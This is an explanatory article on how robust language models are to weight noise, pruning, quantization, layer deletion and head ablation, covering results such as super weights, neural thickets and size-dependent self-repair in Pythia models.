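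The same formula applies to rounding if the rounding errors behave like independent noise. When the allowed values are a distance $\Delta$ apart, the errors lie between $-\Delta/2$ and $\Delta/2$ and have a variance of about $\Delta^2/12$. Removing one bit doubles the spacing, which quadruples the predicted increase in loss. Going from 8 bits to 4 multiplies that increase by 256, but it may still be small if the curvature is low enough.

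### Choosing which weights to delete

Deleting weight $k$ means changing it by $-w_k$. Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method that Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla introduced in 1989, estimates the cost of this from the second-order formula. It ignores the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian and gives each weight a saliency of

$$s_k = \tfrac12 H_{kk}\,w_k^2 .$$

The engineer deletes the weights with the lowest saliency, retrains the network and repeats. Deleting a large weight can raise the loss less than deleting a small one if the loss is much less sensitive to the large weight.

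In the two-weight example, each weight has a saliency of $\tfrac12 \times 1 \times 0.5^2 = 0.125$ at the point (0.5, 0.5), and deleting either one raises the loss by exactly that amount. Deleting both raises it by 0.5, twice the sum of their saliencies, because of the Hessian's off-diagonal entries. Tests that delete one weight at a time can therefore make every weight look dispensable, although the model can't lose them all. If only the first weight is deleted, raising the other to 1 brings the loss back to zero. A successor method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, calculates such adjustments from the full Hessian.

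A full Hessian for a billion weights would have $10^{18}$ entries, so pruning methods for language models need shortcuts. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* proposes one called Wanda, which scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input. This score is closely related to the older saliency. Deleting a weight $w$ with input $x$ changes the layer's output by $wx$, so the squared error over many tokens is $w^2\sum x^2$, the square of Wanda's score. Wanda therefore estimates the damage to one layer's output rather than to the model's loss.

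### Where the approximation fails

The expansion holds only for small changes, which excludes deleting a large weight, let alone a layer. The gradient may also be nonzero, because pretraining at best brings the weights close to a minimum of the average loss over its training text, and this need not be a minimum for arithmetic or chemistry. The gradient term averages to zero over random noise, since $\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ are equally likely, but any single draw can make the model better or worse at a particular task.

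Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, moved the weights of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in random directions and tested their knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusal of harmful requests. Benchmark scores stayed almost constant up to some distance and then collapsed, rather than following a quadratic curve. Different random directions gave nearly the same result. For Qwen2.5-7B, a statistical test showed with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions leave the safety score intact at a noise level of $\sigma = 0.01$.

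When Chen and colleagues used measures based on likelihood, the curves were smooth and had no flat region. So part of the apparent stability comes from scoring each answer as right or wrong, which hides a loss of confidence until the answer changes. They argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because the models often wrote differently structured sentences within the flat region and still reached the right answer. The flat region also widened during training, and they widened it further in a 127-million-parameter model by adding noise to the weights at every training step.

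### Skipping and swapping layers

Deleting a layer is too large a change for the second-order argument, but the residual stream offers another explanation, which comes from work on image classifiers with the same additive design. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) wrote the output of each block as its input plus a correction, $y_i = y_{i-1} + f_i(y_{i-1})$. A signal can go through $f_i$ or around it, so a network with $n$ blocks has $2^n$ paths from input to output, and deleting a block leaves half of them intact. In a conventional network, each layer receives only the output of the previous one, so deleting any layer breaks the only path.

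Veit and colleagues tested this by deleting layers from trained networks. In VGG, a conventional design, removing any one of 15 layers reduced accuracy to chance. In a residual network with 54 blocks, deleting any one block had no noticeable effect unless that block reduced the image's resolution, and then the effect was modest. The error rate was still around 20% after ten deletions, which leave fewer than one in a thousand of the network's paths. It rose gradually as they shuffled more blocks into the wrong order.

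They concluded that residual networks behave like ensembles, collections of models whose predictions are averaged. The comparison is loose because each block applies a non-linear function to the sum of everything before it, so the paths through the network aren't independent models. But the experiments show that the blocks depend on one another much less than the layers of a conventional network do.

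In 2023, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* repeated the deletion test on a transformer. Only the first layer was crucial, and removing any other raised perplexity by an almost imperceptible amount. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) compared deleting a layer with swapping two adjacent layers in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, tested on a million tokens of text. The altered models kept 72 to 95% of the original prediction accuracy without retraining. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one.

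The additive design explains why. If two neighbouring layers compute $f$ and $g$ from a stream $x$, the original and swapped orders give

$$x + f(x) + g\big(x+f(x)\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad x + g(x) + f\big(x+g(x)\big).$$

Swapping two neighbouring layers keeps a contribution from each in the sum of layer outputs, whereas deleting a layer removes its contribution. The swap changes the sum only to the extent that one layer's output affects what the other adds. It usually does some damage, because in many models a layer partly cancels what the previous layer added.

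Networks are much more sensitive to changes in their first and last layers. Lad and colleagues found that deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic, and they suggest that this layer is an extension of the step that turns tokens into vectors. Without it, all later layers receive inputs unlike any in training. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia but not in GPT-2. They also suspect that GPT-2 tolerates deletions better partly because each of its layers has fewer parameters, so deleting one removes less.

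More recent experiments show which layers are interchangeable. *No Free Swap* (2026) swapped pairs of layers in GPT-2 Medium, including non-adjacent ones. Most swaps within layers 3 to 12 changed the next-token distribution by a KL divergence below 0.10, while every swap involving the first or last layer exceeded 2.0. The best pair averaged 0.036 but reached 0.25 at worst, so a small average can hide larger local changes. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-8B, the blocks of layers one can skip or repeat are mostly those with similar activations. Running layers 18 to 22 twice raised accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, which suggests that a layer doesn't always need the exact output of the layer that normally precedes it.

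### Neural Thickets

Noise on the weights can also improve a model. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added Gaussian noise to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and measured how often a noisy copy beat the original on a given task. They define the solution density as

$$\delta(m) = \mathbb{P}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[s(w+\varepsilon) \ge s(w) + m\big],$$

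where $s$ is the score and $m$ the required improvement. With $m = 0$, this is the probability that the noise does no harm. With $m = 0.05$, it is the probability of gaining at least five percentage points. At $\sigma = 0.001$, the density rose steadily with model size for several values of $m$.

Gan and Isola ranked 500 noisy copies on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry. They found that the successful copies were mostly specialists, which did well on one task but often badly on others. The rankings for different tasks agreed less in larger models. The average loss can therefore stay flat while performance on individual tasks changes a lot, as long as the improvements and declines roughly cancel.

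Gan and Isola then turned the noise into a training method. It creates up to 5,000 noisy copies of the model, keeps the 50 that score best on a small set of examples, and chooses each answer by a vote among their outputs. The method mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning with the same amount of training compute. Gan and Isola take this as evidence that large pretrained models are surrounded by a "thicket" of task experts. But some of the apparent expertise was superficial. With Qwen2.5-3B on school mathematics problems, 19.0% of all test answers became correct only because the format improved, and 12.3% because the model solved a problem it had previously got wrong.

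In October 2026, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues reproduced the gains and then obtained similar ones without changing the weights (*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*). For each copy of the model, they drew one random number for every token in the vocabulary and added these numbers to the logits at each step. The numbers stayed the same for all questions, so one copy might always slightly favour "so" over "therefore". The selection and voting worked as before. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, this raised the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for weight noise with the same number of copies. In a larger comparison, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each did better on three of the other six.

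Noise in a single layer also produced much of the gain. Dufour and colleagues explain this with a first-order expansion of the logits, in which any small enough change to the weights, wherever it occurs, shifts the logits in proportion to the change. They tested how well this expansion predicted which tokens would flip when they added noise to OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's weights.

| Noise level σ | Changes of the top token that the linear prediction reproduces |
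|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 94.7% |
| 0.001 | 89.7% |
| 0.002 | 75.9% |
| 0.004 | 47.2% |
| 0.006 | 25.3% |

At the noise level used to measure solution density, shaking the weights mostly shifts token preferences slightly rather than changing the computation. The linear approximation no longer holds beyond about four times that level.

The gains then come largely from generating varied answers, selecting among the noisy copies and voting. Random sampling with a majority vote reached 77.7% on MATH-500 without any selection. Selection mattered more for weak models. On a chemistry classification task, selected noisy copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 24.9%, far above sampling, but mainly because they gave the most common label on 76% of the questions. Giving that label every time would have scored 31.9%.

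This is a strong objection to the claim that the gains require experts hidden in the surrounding weights. But it doesn't refute the measured rise in solution density or rule out useful structure near the pretrained weights, and Dufour and colleagues tested language models only up to 7 billion parameters.

In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (November 2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić try to explain why random noise can improve some behaviours but not others. For each task, they trained one vector per layer and added it to the model's activations, using the same vector for every input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, as much as a standard fine-tuning method. They infer that the models already had most of the required abilities and needed only the right shift in activations to use them.

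They then scaled and rotated such vectors to see how precise their length and direction had to be. For nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language, the models typically kept at least 90% of the gain when the vector was between 0.80 and 1.34 times its trained length, or rotated up to 34 degrees from its trained direction. Adding random noise to the weights produced a lasting improvement more often when this region was wider. In the eight models where this random search succeeded at all, it found such an improvement for none of the behaviours with regions in the narrowest quarter and for 17% of those with regions in the widest quarter.

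That fits the idea that noise sometimes pushes a model into a state it can easily reach anyway. Width probably isn't the only factor, since its correlation with success was only moderate (0.43) and Gröger and colleagues measured it by changing activations, not weights. Their account is compatible with the logit experiment because neither requires the noise to create a new ability.

### The few weights that matter

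This tolerance has exceptions. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that deleting one particular weight from Llama-7B makes the model produce gibberish. For comparison, they deleted 7,000 other unusually large weights, some larger than this one.

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 5.67 |
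| One "super weight" set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.08 |

The super weight is in the second matrix of an early MLP layer. It multiplies an already large input and writes a huge value into one entry of the residual stream. Later layers only add to the stream, so this value persists through the rest of the network at the same position and size, whatever the prompt. The same design that lets the model tolerate a missing layer therefore also carries one weight's effect to every later layer. When Yu and colleagues deleted the weight but restored the huge activation by hand, the model recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so losing the activation explains only part of the damage.

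Without the super weight, common words such as "the" become the model's top predictions. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigned "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. Yu and colleagues found between one and six super weights in each model they examined.

According to Yu and colleagues, earlier studies found that a few entries of the activation vectors, called outlier dimensions, have exceptionally large values, and that compressed models need them to keep their quality. These outliers are a particular problem for quantization. Sixteen evenly spaced levels between −1 and 1 are 0.13 apart. If the scale must also include a single value of 60, the levels are about 4 apart, and all the values between −1 and 1 round to the same number. Reducing the outlier avoids this but may destroy something the model needs, so quantization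 methods often store such values separately at higher precision.

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (July 2026) deleted the super weights that Yu and colleagues had listed for five models, and perplexity rose enormously in all five. In five other models, deleting the two largest weights in the same type of matrix had no measurable effect. They conclude that super weights are not universal, but the second test can't establish that because they chose the weights by size. Size alone is a poor guide, so Yu and colleagues locate super weights by looking for spikes in the activations, and the replication didn't apply that search to the other five models.

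Accuracy can be a coarse measure of damage. In the replication, deleting two weights from OLMo-7B raised its perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, yet its accuracy on a set of multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, still well above the roughly 25% expected from guessing. A model can still rank four given answers fairly well when it can hardly predict ordinary text any more.

Influence is similarly concentrated at other scales. Cui and Wang (2024), in *Cherry on Top*, report that in many model families a small subset of parameters has disproportionate influence, while the great majority have very little. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* covers models that send each token through only a few of many parallel MLP blocks, called "experts", and describes a handful of experts that are crucial.

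In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) ranked neurons by importance in models that process both images and text, then switched them off, starting with the most important. Switching off five neurons in the language part of LLaVA-1.5-7B was enough to make it output only end-of-text tokens. InstructBLIP, a model of similar size, took between 1,200 and 10,600, depending on the kind of object in the images. Part of this difference may come from the ranking method, because they used activation size alone for LLaVA and combined it with gradients for InstructBLIP.

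### Random and targeted damage

Robustness to random damage is weak evidence of robustness to targeted damage. Mistral 7B still worked fairly well with a random half of its attention neurons ablated. But when Subramanian and colleagues set one particular weight to zero, its accuracy on the science questions fell from 80.3% to 25.6%, which is no better than guessing. A test that deletes a random 1% of the weights has only a 1% chance of hitting that one, so someone could run many such tests and conclude that the model is safe to prune at random.

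Chen and colleagues made the same comparison for changes to all the weights at once. They searched for the direction that harmed the model most, at the same length as the random noise, and every ability they tested collapsed after a very short move. They also derived a guarantee that covers changes in any direction, including the worst. It applies to a model that runs with random noise on its weights. If its average score under noise of level $\sigma$ is $p$, then after a further change of length $r$ the score is at least

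$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Qwen2.5-7B they use $\sigma = 0.003$ and a safety score of 0.9. The guarantee then drops to 0.5 at a length of only 0.004, whereas the random noise itself, spread over 7 billion weights, has a length of about 250. The model may well tolerate longer targeted changes than the guarantee covers, but its tolerance of random noise can't be used to prove it.

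Real alterations lie between these extremes, because training moves the weights in directions that matter for some task. Chen and colleagues found that moving the weights of Qwen2.5-7B in the direction of an official further-trained version was about as harmless as adding random noise. Scores fell sooner in the direction produced by fine-tuning on a general set of instructions. In the direction produced by ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful requests, the model's refusals collapsed quickly, while its scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge stayed intact.

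## Do larger models hide damage better than smaller ones?

Larger models have more heads and layers, so they may have more spare parts that can take over when one fails. Several experiments seem to confirm this, but most of them measure only the output, which doesn't show whether larger models compensate better. The same intervention may change a large model's output less because the rest of the network made up for more of the loss, or because the intervention removed less of what the model needed.

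### The comparison with cognitive reserve

In *Too Big to Fail*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2024) switched off, or masked, attention heads in GPT-2 models of different sizes to imitate the effects of dementia. Earlier work had found that masking a model's attention layers changes its perplexity in ways that reflect the language anomalies of people with Alzheimer's disease. Li and colleagues had to mask a larger share of the heads in a larger GPT-2 model to produce a similar decline, so masking the same share did less harm to the larger model.

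They compare this with cognitive and brain reserve, the idea that people with more neurons and more efficient processing are more resilient when the brain degenerates. *Bilingualism*, an article on healthy ageing, distinguishes two versions. In brain reserve, the existing networks withstand more damage because they are more efficient, perhaps thanks to more synapses or a larger brain. In neuronal compensation, the brain recruits areas it doesn't normally use for the lost skill.

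Spare capacity in the intact model is roughly like brain reserve, and self-repair is roughly like neuronal compensation. Perplexity after masking can't distinguish spare capacity from self-repair, so the GPT-2 result is evidence that larger models tolerate more masking, but it doesn't establish that their remaining heads respond more strongly.

### Pruning half of the weights

Early work on pruning found a similar trend. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) deleted half of the weights in nearly every matrix of the OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Their method goes layer by layer, deleting the weights whose loss is easiest to offset and adjusting the rest so that the layer's output on sample text changes as little as possible. For comparison, they also deleted the smallest weights without adjusting the rest.

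| OPT model | Perplexity, original | Half deleted, rest adjusted | Smallest half deleted, no adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 27.66 | 36.85 | 193 |
| 1.3B | 14.62 | 17.46 | about 17,000 |
| 6.7B | 10.86 | 11.55 | 969 |
| 30B | 9.56 | 9.79 | 168 |
| 66B | 9.34 | 9.32 | about 4,200 |
| 175B | 8.35 | 8.21 | about 43,000 |

With adjustment, perplexity rose by a third in the smallest model and fell slightly in the two largest. The trend isn't entirely smooth, since perplexity rose more in the 13B model than in the 6.7B one. Frantar and Alistarh speculate that large models are easier to prune because they have more parameters than they need, but they didn't test this.

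The last column shows the opposite trend. Crude pruning ruined every model, and larger ones generally deteriorated faster. OPT-175B could lose only about 10% of its weights this way before its accuracy suffered, compared with up to 60% when the pruning method adjusted the remaining weights. The large models clearly had a lot of redundancy, but exploiting it required that adjustment. Because the adjustment is made before the model runs, the good scores are little evidence of whether later components respond to damage.

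### Copying in GPT-2 and Pythia

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) tested how well models can copy a repeated sequence after losing their induction heads. Each prompt contained 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens. Because the tokens are random, a model can predict the second block only by copying the first, so the drop in average loss between the blocks measures copying. In each model, Wang found the five heads that attended most strongly to the earlier token to be copied and replaced their outputs with averages.

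| Model | Heads | Loss on the repeated tokens, intact | With five heads ablated | Share of copying destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 0.21 | 7.65 | 60.8% |
| GPT-2 medium | 384 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 4.7% |
| GPT-2 large | 720 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 3.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 7.33 | 17.34 | 60.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 0.41 | 5.43 | 41.3% |

The three GPT-2 models copied about equally well before ablation, but the same ablation severely impaired copying in the smallest and hardly affected it in the other two. Wang also used the models' weights to sort heads into communities whose members are well placed to pass information to one another. In GPT-2 medium, ablating the community of 47 heads that contained the five induction heads eliminated 93.4% of the copying. Ablating only the other 42 heads still eliminated 75.4%.

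Wang attributes the small effect in the larger GPT-2 models to compensation. That is plausible, but Wang chose the heads by where they attend, and a head can attend to the right token while contributing little to predicting it. Five heads are also 3.5% of the heads in GPT-2 small but only 0.7% in GPT-2 large. Without measuring what the five heads contributed, we can't tell how much of that contribution the other heads replaced. Size alone can't explain the pattern either, because Pythia-2.8B has more heads than GPT-2 large and still lost two fifths of its copying.

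### An accounting identity for repair

Gupta and colleagues supply the missing measurement for the Mary and John task. They write the logit difference between the two names as a sum of every component's direct contribution, using the final rescaling factor of the intact run. Damaging some of the heads that retrieve the correct name changes this sum in several places:

- $D$, the deficit, is the direct contribution that the damaged heads lose.
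- $R$, the release, is the amount by which copy-suppression heads subtract less than before.
- $B$, the backup response, is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLP layers.
- $N$ is the change that the component contributions don't account for, which comes from the final rescaling.
- $H$, the harm, is the resulting drop in the logit difference.

The logit difference changes by $-D + R + B + N$, and $H$ is the same change with its sign reversed, so

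$$H = D - R - B - N .$$

In the earlier example of GPT-2 XL without ten of its retrieval heads, $R$ was 0.32 logits, $B$ was 0.51 and $N$ was 0.14, so $H = D - 0.97$. If any of the three repair terms is negative, the corresponding part of the network adds to the harm.

The identity follows from the definitions, so no experiment could contradict it. It is useful because it makes damage comparable across models. Two models that lose the same number of heads may lose very different amounts of support for the right answer, but a researcher can tune the ablation until $D$ is the same in both and then compare $H$.

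### The same deficit in six Pythia models

Gupta and colleagues did this for six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. These models suit the comparison because all six were trained on the same text in the same order. They also all score the correct name higher on 99 to 100% of the prompts, by an average of 3.95 to 5.05 logits, so the comparison varies size while keeping the tested ability roughly constant.

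Removing ten heads took away between 1.3 and 3.7 logits, depending on the model. The rest of the network restored about 80% of the loss in Pythia-410M and about 29% in Pythia-12B. Because the losses were unequal, Gupta and colleagues also estimated the effect of an equal 0.5-logit loss in every model, by interpolating between ablations of different numbers of heads. Pythia-410M restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost. In Pythia-12B, about 0.38 logits of the loss remained at the output.

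They then fixed the ablations in advance and applied them to 2,000 new prompts. The deficit was about 0.8 logits in each model. The table gives the rounded results in logits.

| Pythia model | Deficit $D$ | Release $R$ | Other heads | MLP layers and rescaling | Harm $H$ | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.11 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.04 | −0.23 | 128% |
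| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smaller models repaired everything, while the three larger ones repaired less than half. This looks more like a step between 1.4B and 2.8B than a gradual decline, but with only one trained model per size, another set of training runs might put the step somewhere else.

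The small models also differed in how they repaired the damage. At 410M, most of the repair came from weaker copy suppression. At 1B and 1.4B, copy suppression contributed nothing, and nearly all of the repair came from other heads. At 1B, a single head accounted for at least 90% of the helpful changes among those heads.

Gupta and colleagues emphasise copy suppression to explain the trend. In the intact 410M model, the suppressing heads subtract about 1.1 logits, a quarter of the final margin, and can restore that amount after damage. At 12B they subtract only 0.2. This drop accounts for much of the difference between the smallest and largest models but not for the strong repair at 1B and 1.4B.

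To find out why small models suppress more, Gupta and colleagues applied the final rescaling and unembedding to the residual stream after every layer, which gives the model's provisional answer at each point. In the four smaller models, the correct name's margin over the wrong one rose above its final value and then fell back. In the two largest, it was highest at the end. They suggest that small models overshoot and need late suppression to correct it, while large ones form the answer more precisely. But the overshoot depends on the measure. When they compared the correct name with the average of all other tokens instead, the average score peaked at the last layer in all six models.

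### Freezing the heads that respond

A small net response can mean that few heads react, or that many react but their effects partly cancel. To distinguish between these, Gupta and colleagues ran the freezing test described for Pythia-410M at all six model sizes. The backup heads they froze accounted for 90% of the helpful changes in a separate set of prompts.

| Pythia model | Deficit | Harm, all heads free | Backup heads frozen | Backup and suppression heads frozen |
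|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

Freezing the backup heads increased the harm at every size. In the 12B model, this added about 0.30 logits, even though the net response of all the other heads was only 0.07. With both groups frozen, the three largest models lost more than the ablated heads had contributed, and Pythia-2.8B lost about twice as much. Evidently, the original damage spreads to later computations in these models, and the responding heads limit it.

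The larger models still compensate for damage, but the compensation is spread across more heads (34 at 12B, compared with nine at 410M) and produces less net repair. Gupta and colleagues suggest that opposing changes in other heads may cancel much of the benefit, but they leave testing this to future work.

### Rounding and pruning the retrieval heads

Ablation is severe damage, so Gupta and colleagues repeated the accounting with 4-bit rounding of the retrieval heads. This rounding was better calibrated than the deliberately crude test on Pythia-410M. $H/D$, the share of the lost contribution that reaches the output, rose from 0.55 in Pythia-410M to 0.91 in Pythia-12B, with some variation at the sizes in between. In the OPT family, it rose from 0.41 at 125M to 0.98 at 6.7B.

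The target here was again a deficit of 0.5 logits, but two of the models never reached it. In Pythia-2.8B, the largest deficit came from rounding 170 heads and was still below the target. A model can therefore lose little to rounding because rounding hardly disturbs its heads, even if the model repairs only a small part of the disturbance.

The pruning results were mixed. Gupta and colleagues randomly removed half of the eligible heads in each model. For typical selections, repair varied around zero with no clear trend. For "unlucky" selections, which included the most retrieval heads out of up to 200,000 draws, repair was positive at every size but fell as the models grew. This test is harder than the others because removing half of the heads also removes many that might have helped with the repair.

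All of this evidence comes from one task with templated sentences. The error bars show variation among prompts, not among separately trained models. Gupta and colleagues also left the copy-suppression heads unchanged when they rounded and pruned, whereas a real compression tool would alter them too. Their warning that compression can be nearly harmless in small models and damaging in large ones is reasonable for this circuit, but they didn't test it by compressing whole models.

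### Equal shares and equal contributions

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The harm can be written as

$$H = D \times \frac{H}{D},$$

so it depends both on how much an intervention removes and on how much of that gets through. Suppose that some compression method costs a small model 1.0 logit of direct contribution and a large one 0.3, and that half of the loss reaches the output in the small model and 90% in the large one. The small model's margin then falls by 0.5 and the large model's by only 0.27. An output test would rate the large model as more robust, although it repairs a much smaller share of its damage.

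The studies also differ in what they hold constant.

| Comparison | Held equal across sizes | Ability before the damage | Result in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, GPT-2 | Decline in output | Not matched | A larger share of heads must go |
| Frantar and Alistarh, OPT | Share of weights deleted | Not matched (perplexity 27.66 to 8.35) | Less harm with adjustment |
| Wang, GPT-2 | Number of heads | Matched (loss 0.20 to 0.24) | Much less harm |
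| Wang, Pythia | Number of heads | Not matched (loss 7.33 and 0.41) | Somewhat less harm |
| Gupta and colleagues, Pythia | Direct contribution removed | Matched (99 to 100% correct) | More harm |

Only the last comparison equalises both the starting ability and the amount removed, so it is the best evidence about compensation itself, but it is also the narrowest. The others are more relevant to an engineer who wants to delete half of a model's weights and doesn't care why the scores barely change.

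The result also depends on which parts are removed. Pruning tools are designed to remove the weights that a model can most easily spare, and a larger model may well have more of them. Gupta and colleagues instead removed the heads that contributed most. Random damage falls between these two cases, and larger models have a statistical advantage against it that requires no repair. If $n$ heads contribute equally to an answer and each has a 50% chance of removal, the share lost is 50% on average, with a standard deviation of $50\%/\sqrt{n}$. Gupta and colleagues identified 27 retrieval heads in Pythia-1B and 389 in Pythia-12B, which would give standard deviations of about 10 and 2.5 percentage points. Real heads contribute very unequally, so the true spread is wider, but a model that relies on only a few heads will still lose most of their contribution by chance more often. Gan and Isola found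 that noisy copies of larger models more often reach a given improvement, but those changes were also random, so the finding doesn't contradict weak repair after targeted damage.

### The effect of longer training

Large models also tend to differ from small ones in how much text they have seen relative to their size. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, separated the two factors by training models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens and then rounding their weights. With $n$ for the number of parameters, $t$ for the number of training tokens and $b$ for the number of bits, they fitted the added loss as

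$$\Delta L \approx C\,\frac{t^{\alpha}}{n^{\beta}}\,e^{-b/\gamma},$$

where the other letters are positive constants. The cost of rounding falls with size if the amount of text is fixed, and rises with the amount of text if size is fixed. Since $\alpha$ and $\beta$ came out similar, the cost depends roughly on the number of tokens per parameter. Beyond some point, further training adds more to the cost of rounding than it takes off the original loss, so the rounded model gets worse.

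Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, reached a similar conclusion from more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints, most of them saved at different stages of training the Pythia models. Their fit is

$$\Delta L \approx 0.017\,\frac{t^{0.525}}{n^{0.226}\,b^{5.50}} .$$

In the fit by Ouyang and colleagues, making a model ten times larger cuts the loss added by rounding by about 40%, and training it on ten times as much text more than triples that added loss. Together, the two changes double it, whereas in the fit by Kumar and colleagues they would nearly cancel. Ouyang and colleagues predict that rounding to 4 bits will add 0.2 to the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model after about 4.5 trillion training tokens, and to that of a 405-billion-parameter model after about 48 trillion. These are long extrapolations, because their Pythia checkpoints were trained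 on at most 206 billion tokens.

One proposed explanation for the trend is how much the weights still change at each stage of training. Early in training, each weight changes a lot from one checkpoint to the next, so the model has to work with imprecise values. Late in training, the changes are tiny, and rounding pushes the weights outside the range in which they have recently moved.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, argue that both studies confused the effect of the amount of training text with that of the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, so models that have seen different amounts of text may also have had different learning-rate schedules. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, was trained at a constant learning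 rate for about 10 trillion tokens. Its sensitivity to 4-bit rounding rose quickly at the start, stayed fairly level for most of that period and then jumped when the learning rate began to fall.

To check this, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate and lowered the rate at different points between 12 and 100 billion tokens. Sensitivity to rounding after the reduction was about the same in every case. They also repeated part of the experiment by Kumar and colleagues. When the learning rate fell gradually, as in the original experiment, the damage from rounding rose noticeably with the amount of training text. When the rate was constant and then reduced late in training, the damage rose more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and stayed stable in a 160-million-parameter one.

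This is good evidence that the token count is not the main cause in these runs, but it doesn't show that longer training is harmless. Even at a constant learning rate, sensitivity rose slightly. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) also reports that when models are trained with 4-bit rounding, so that the weights can adapt to it, the rounding error falls with model size and rises with training tokens.

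Experiments with random noise agree that longer training makes models more fragile. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, trained small models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero in each run, which avoids comparing finished and unfinished schedules. The same amount of Gaussian noise on the weights raised perplexity more in models that had trained for longer. With enough noise, the longest-trained models ended up worse than some that had seen less text. (Chen and colleagues found that the region in which benchmark scores stay flat widened during training. The two results can coexist, since perplexity registers small losses of confidence that leave the answers unchanged.)

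Fine-tuning had a similar effect in a real model. After instruction tuning, OLMo-1B did worse on several benchmarks if it had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in OLMo-7B up to 3 trillion tokens. Its larger size may have helped, or it may not have reached the point where the decline begins, since 3 trillion tokens is about 3,000 per parameter for OLMo-1B but only 430 for OLMo-7B.

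Training length can't easily explain the weak repair in the larger Pythia models. All the Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is more than 700 tokens per parameter at 410M and 25 at 12B. If heavy training relative to size were the problem, the smallest model should have been the most fragile. A model's sensitivity to rounding seems to be separate from its ability to repair a given loss.

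### Heads that share keys and values

The design of the attention layers may matter more than size. In Pythia, every head computes its own keys and values, the vectors that determine which tokens it attends to and what it copies from them. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. Damage to a shared set affects all the heads that use it.

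*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares Pythia with Qwen2.5, which uses the grouped design. For each task, Venkatesh ablated heads one after another, in order of importance, until performance had fallen by 80%.

| Heads ablated for an 80% loss | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John task | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Copying repeated tokens | 22 | 28 | 6 | 6 |
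| Facts that all tested sizes of the family know | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 |

A four- to fivefold increase in size within each family made less difference than the choice of family. On two of the tasks, a single ablation was enough to disable either Qwen model, so nothing in the network could compensate for the damage. Venkatesh concludes that attention design predicts how concentrated a circuit is better than parameter count does.

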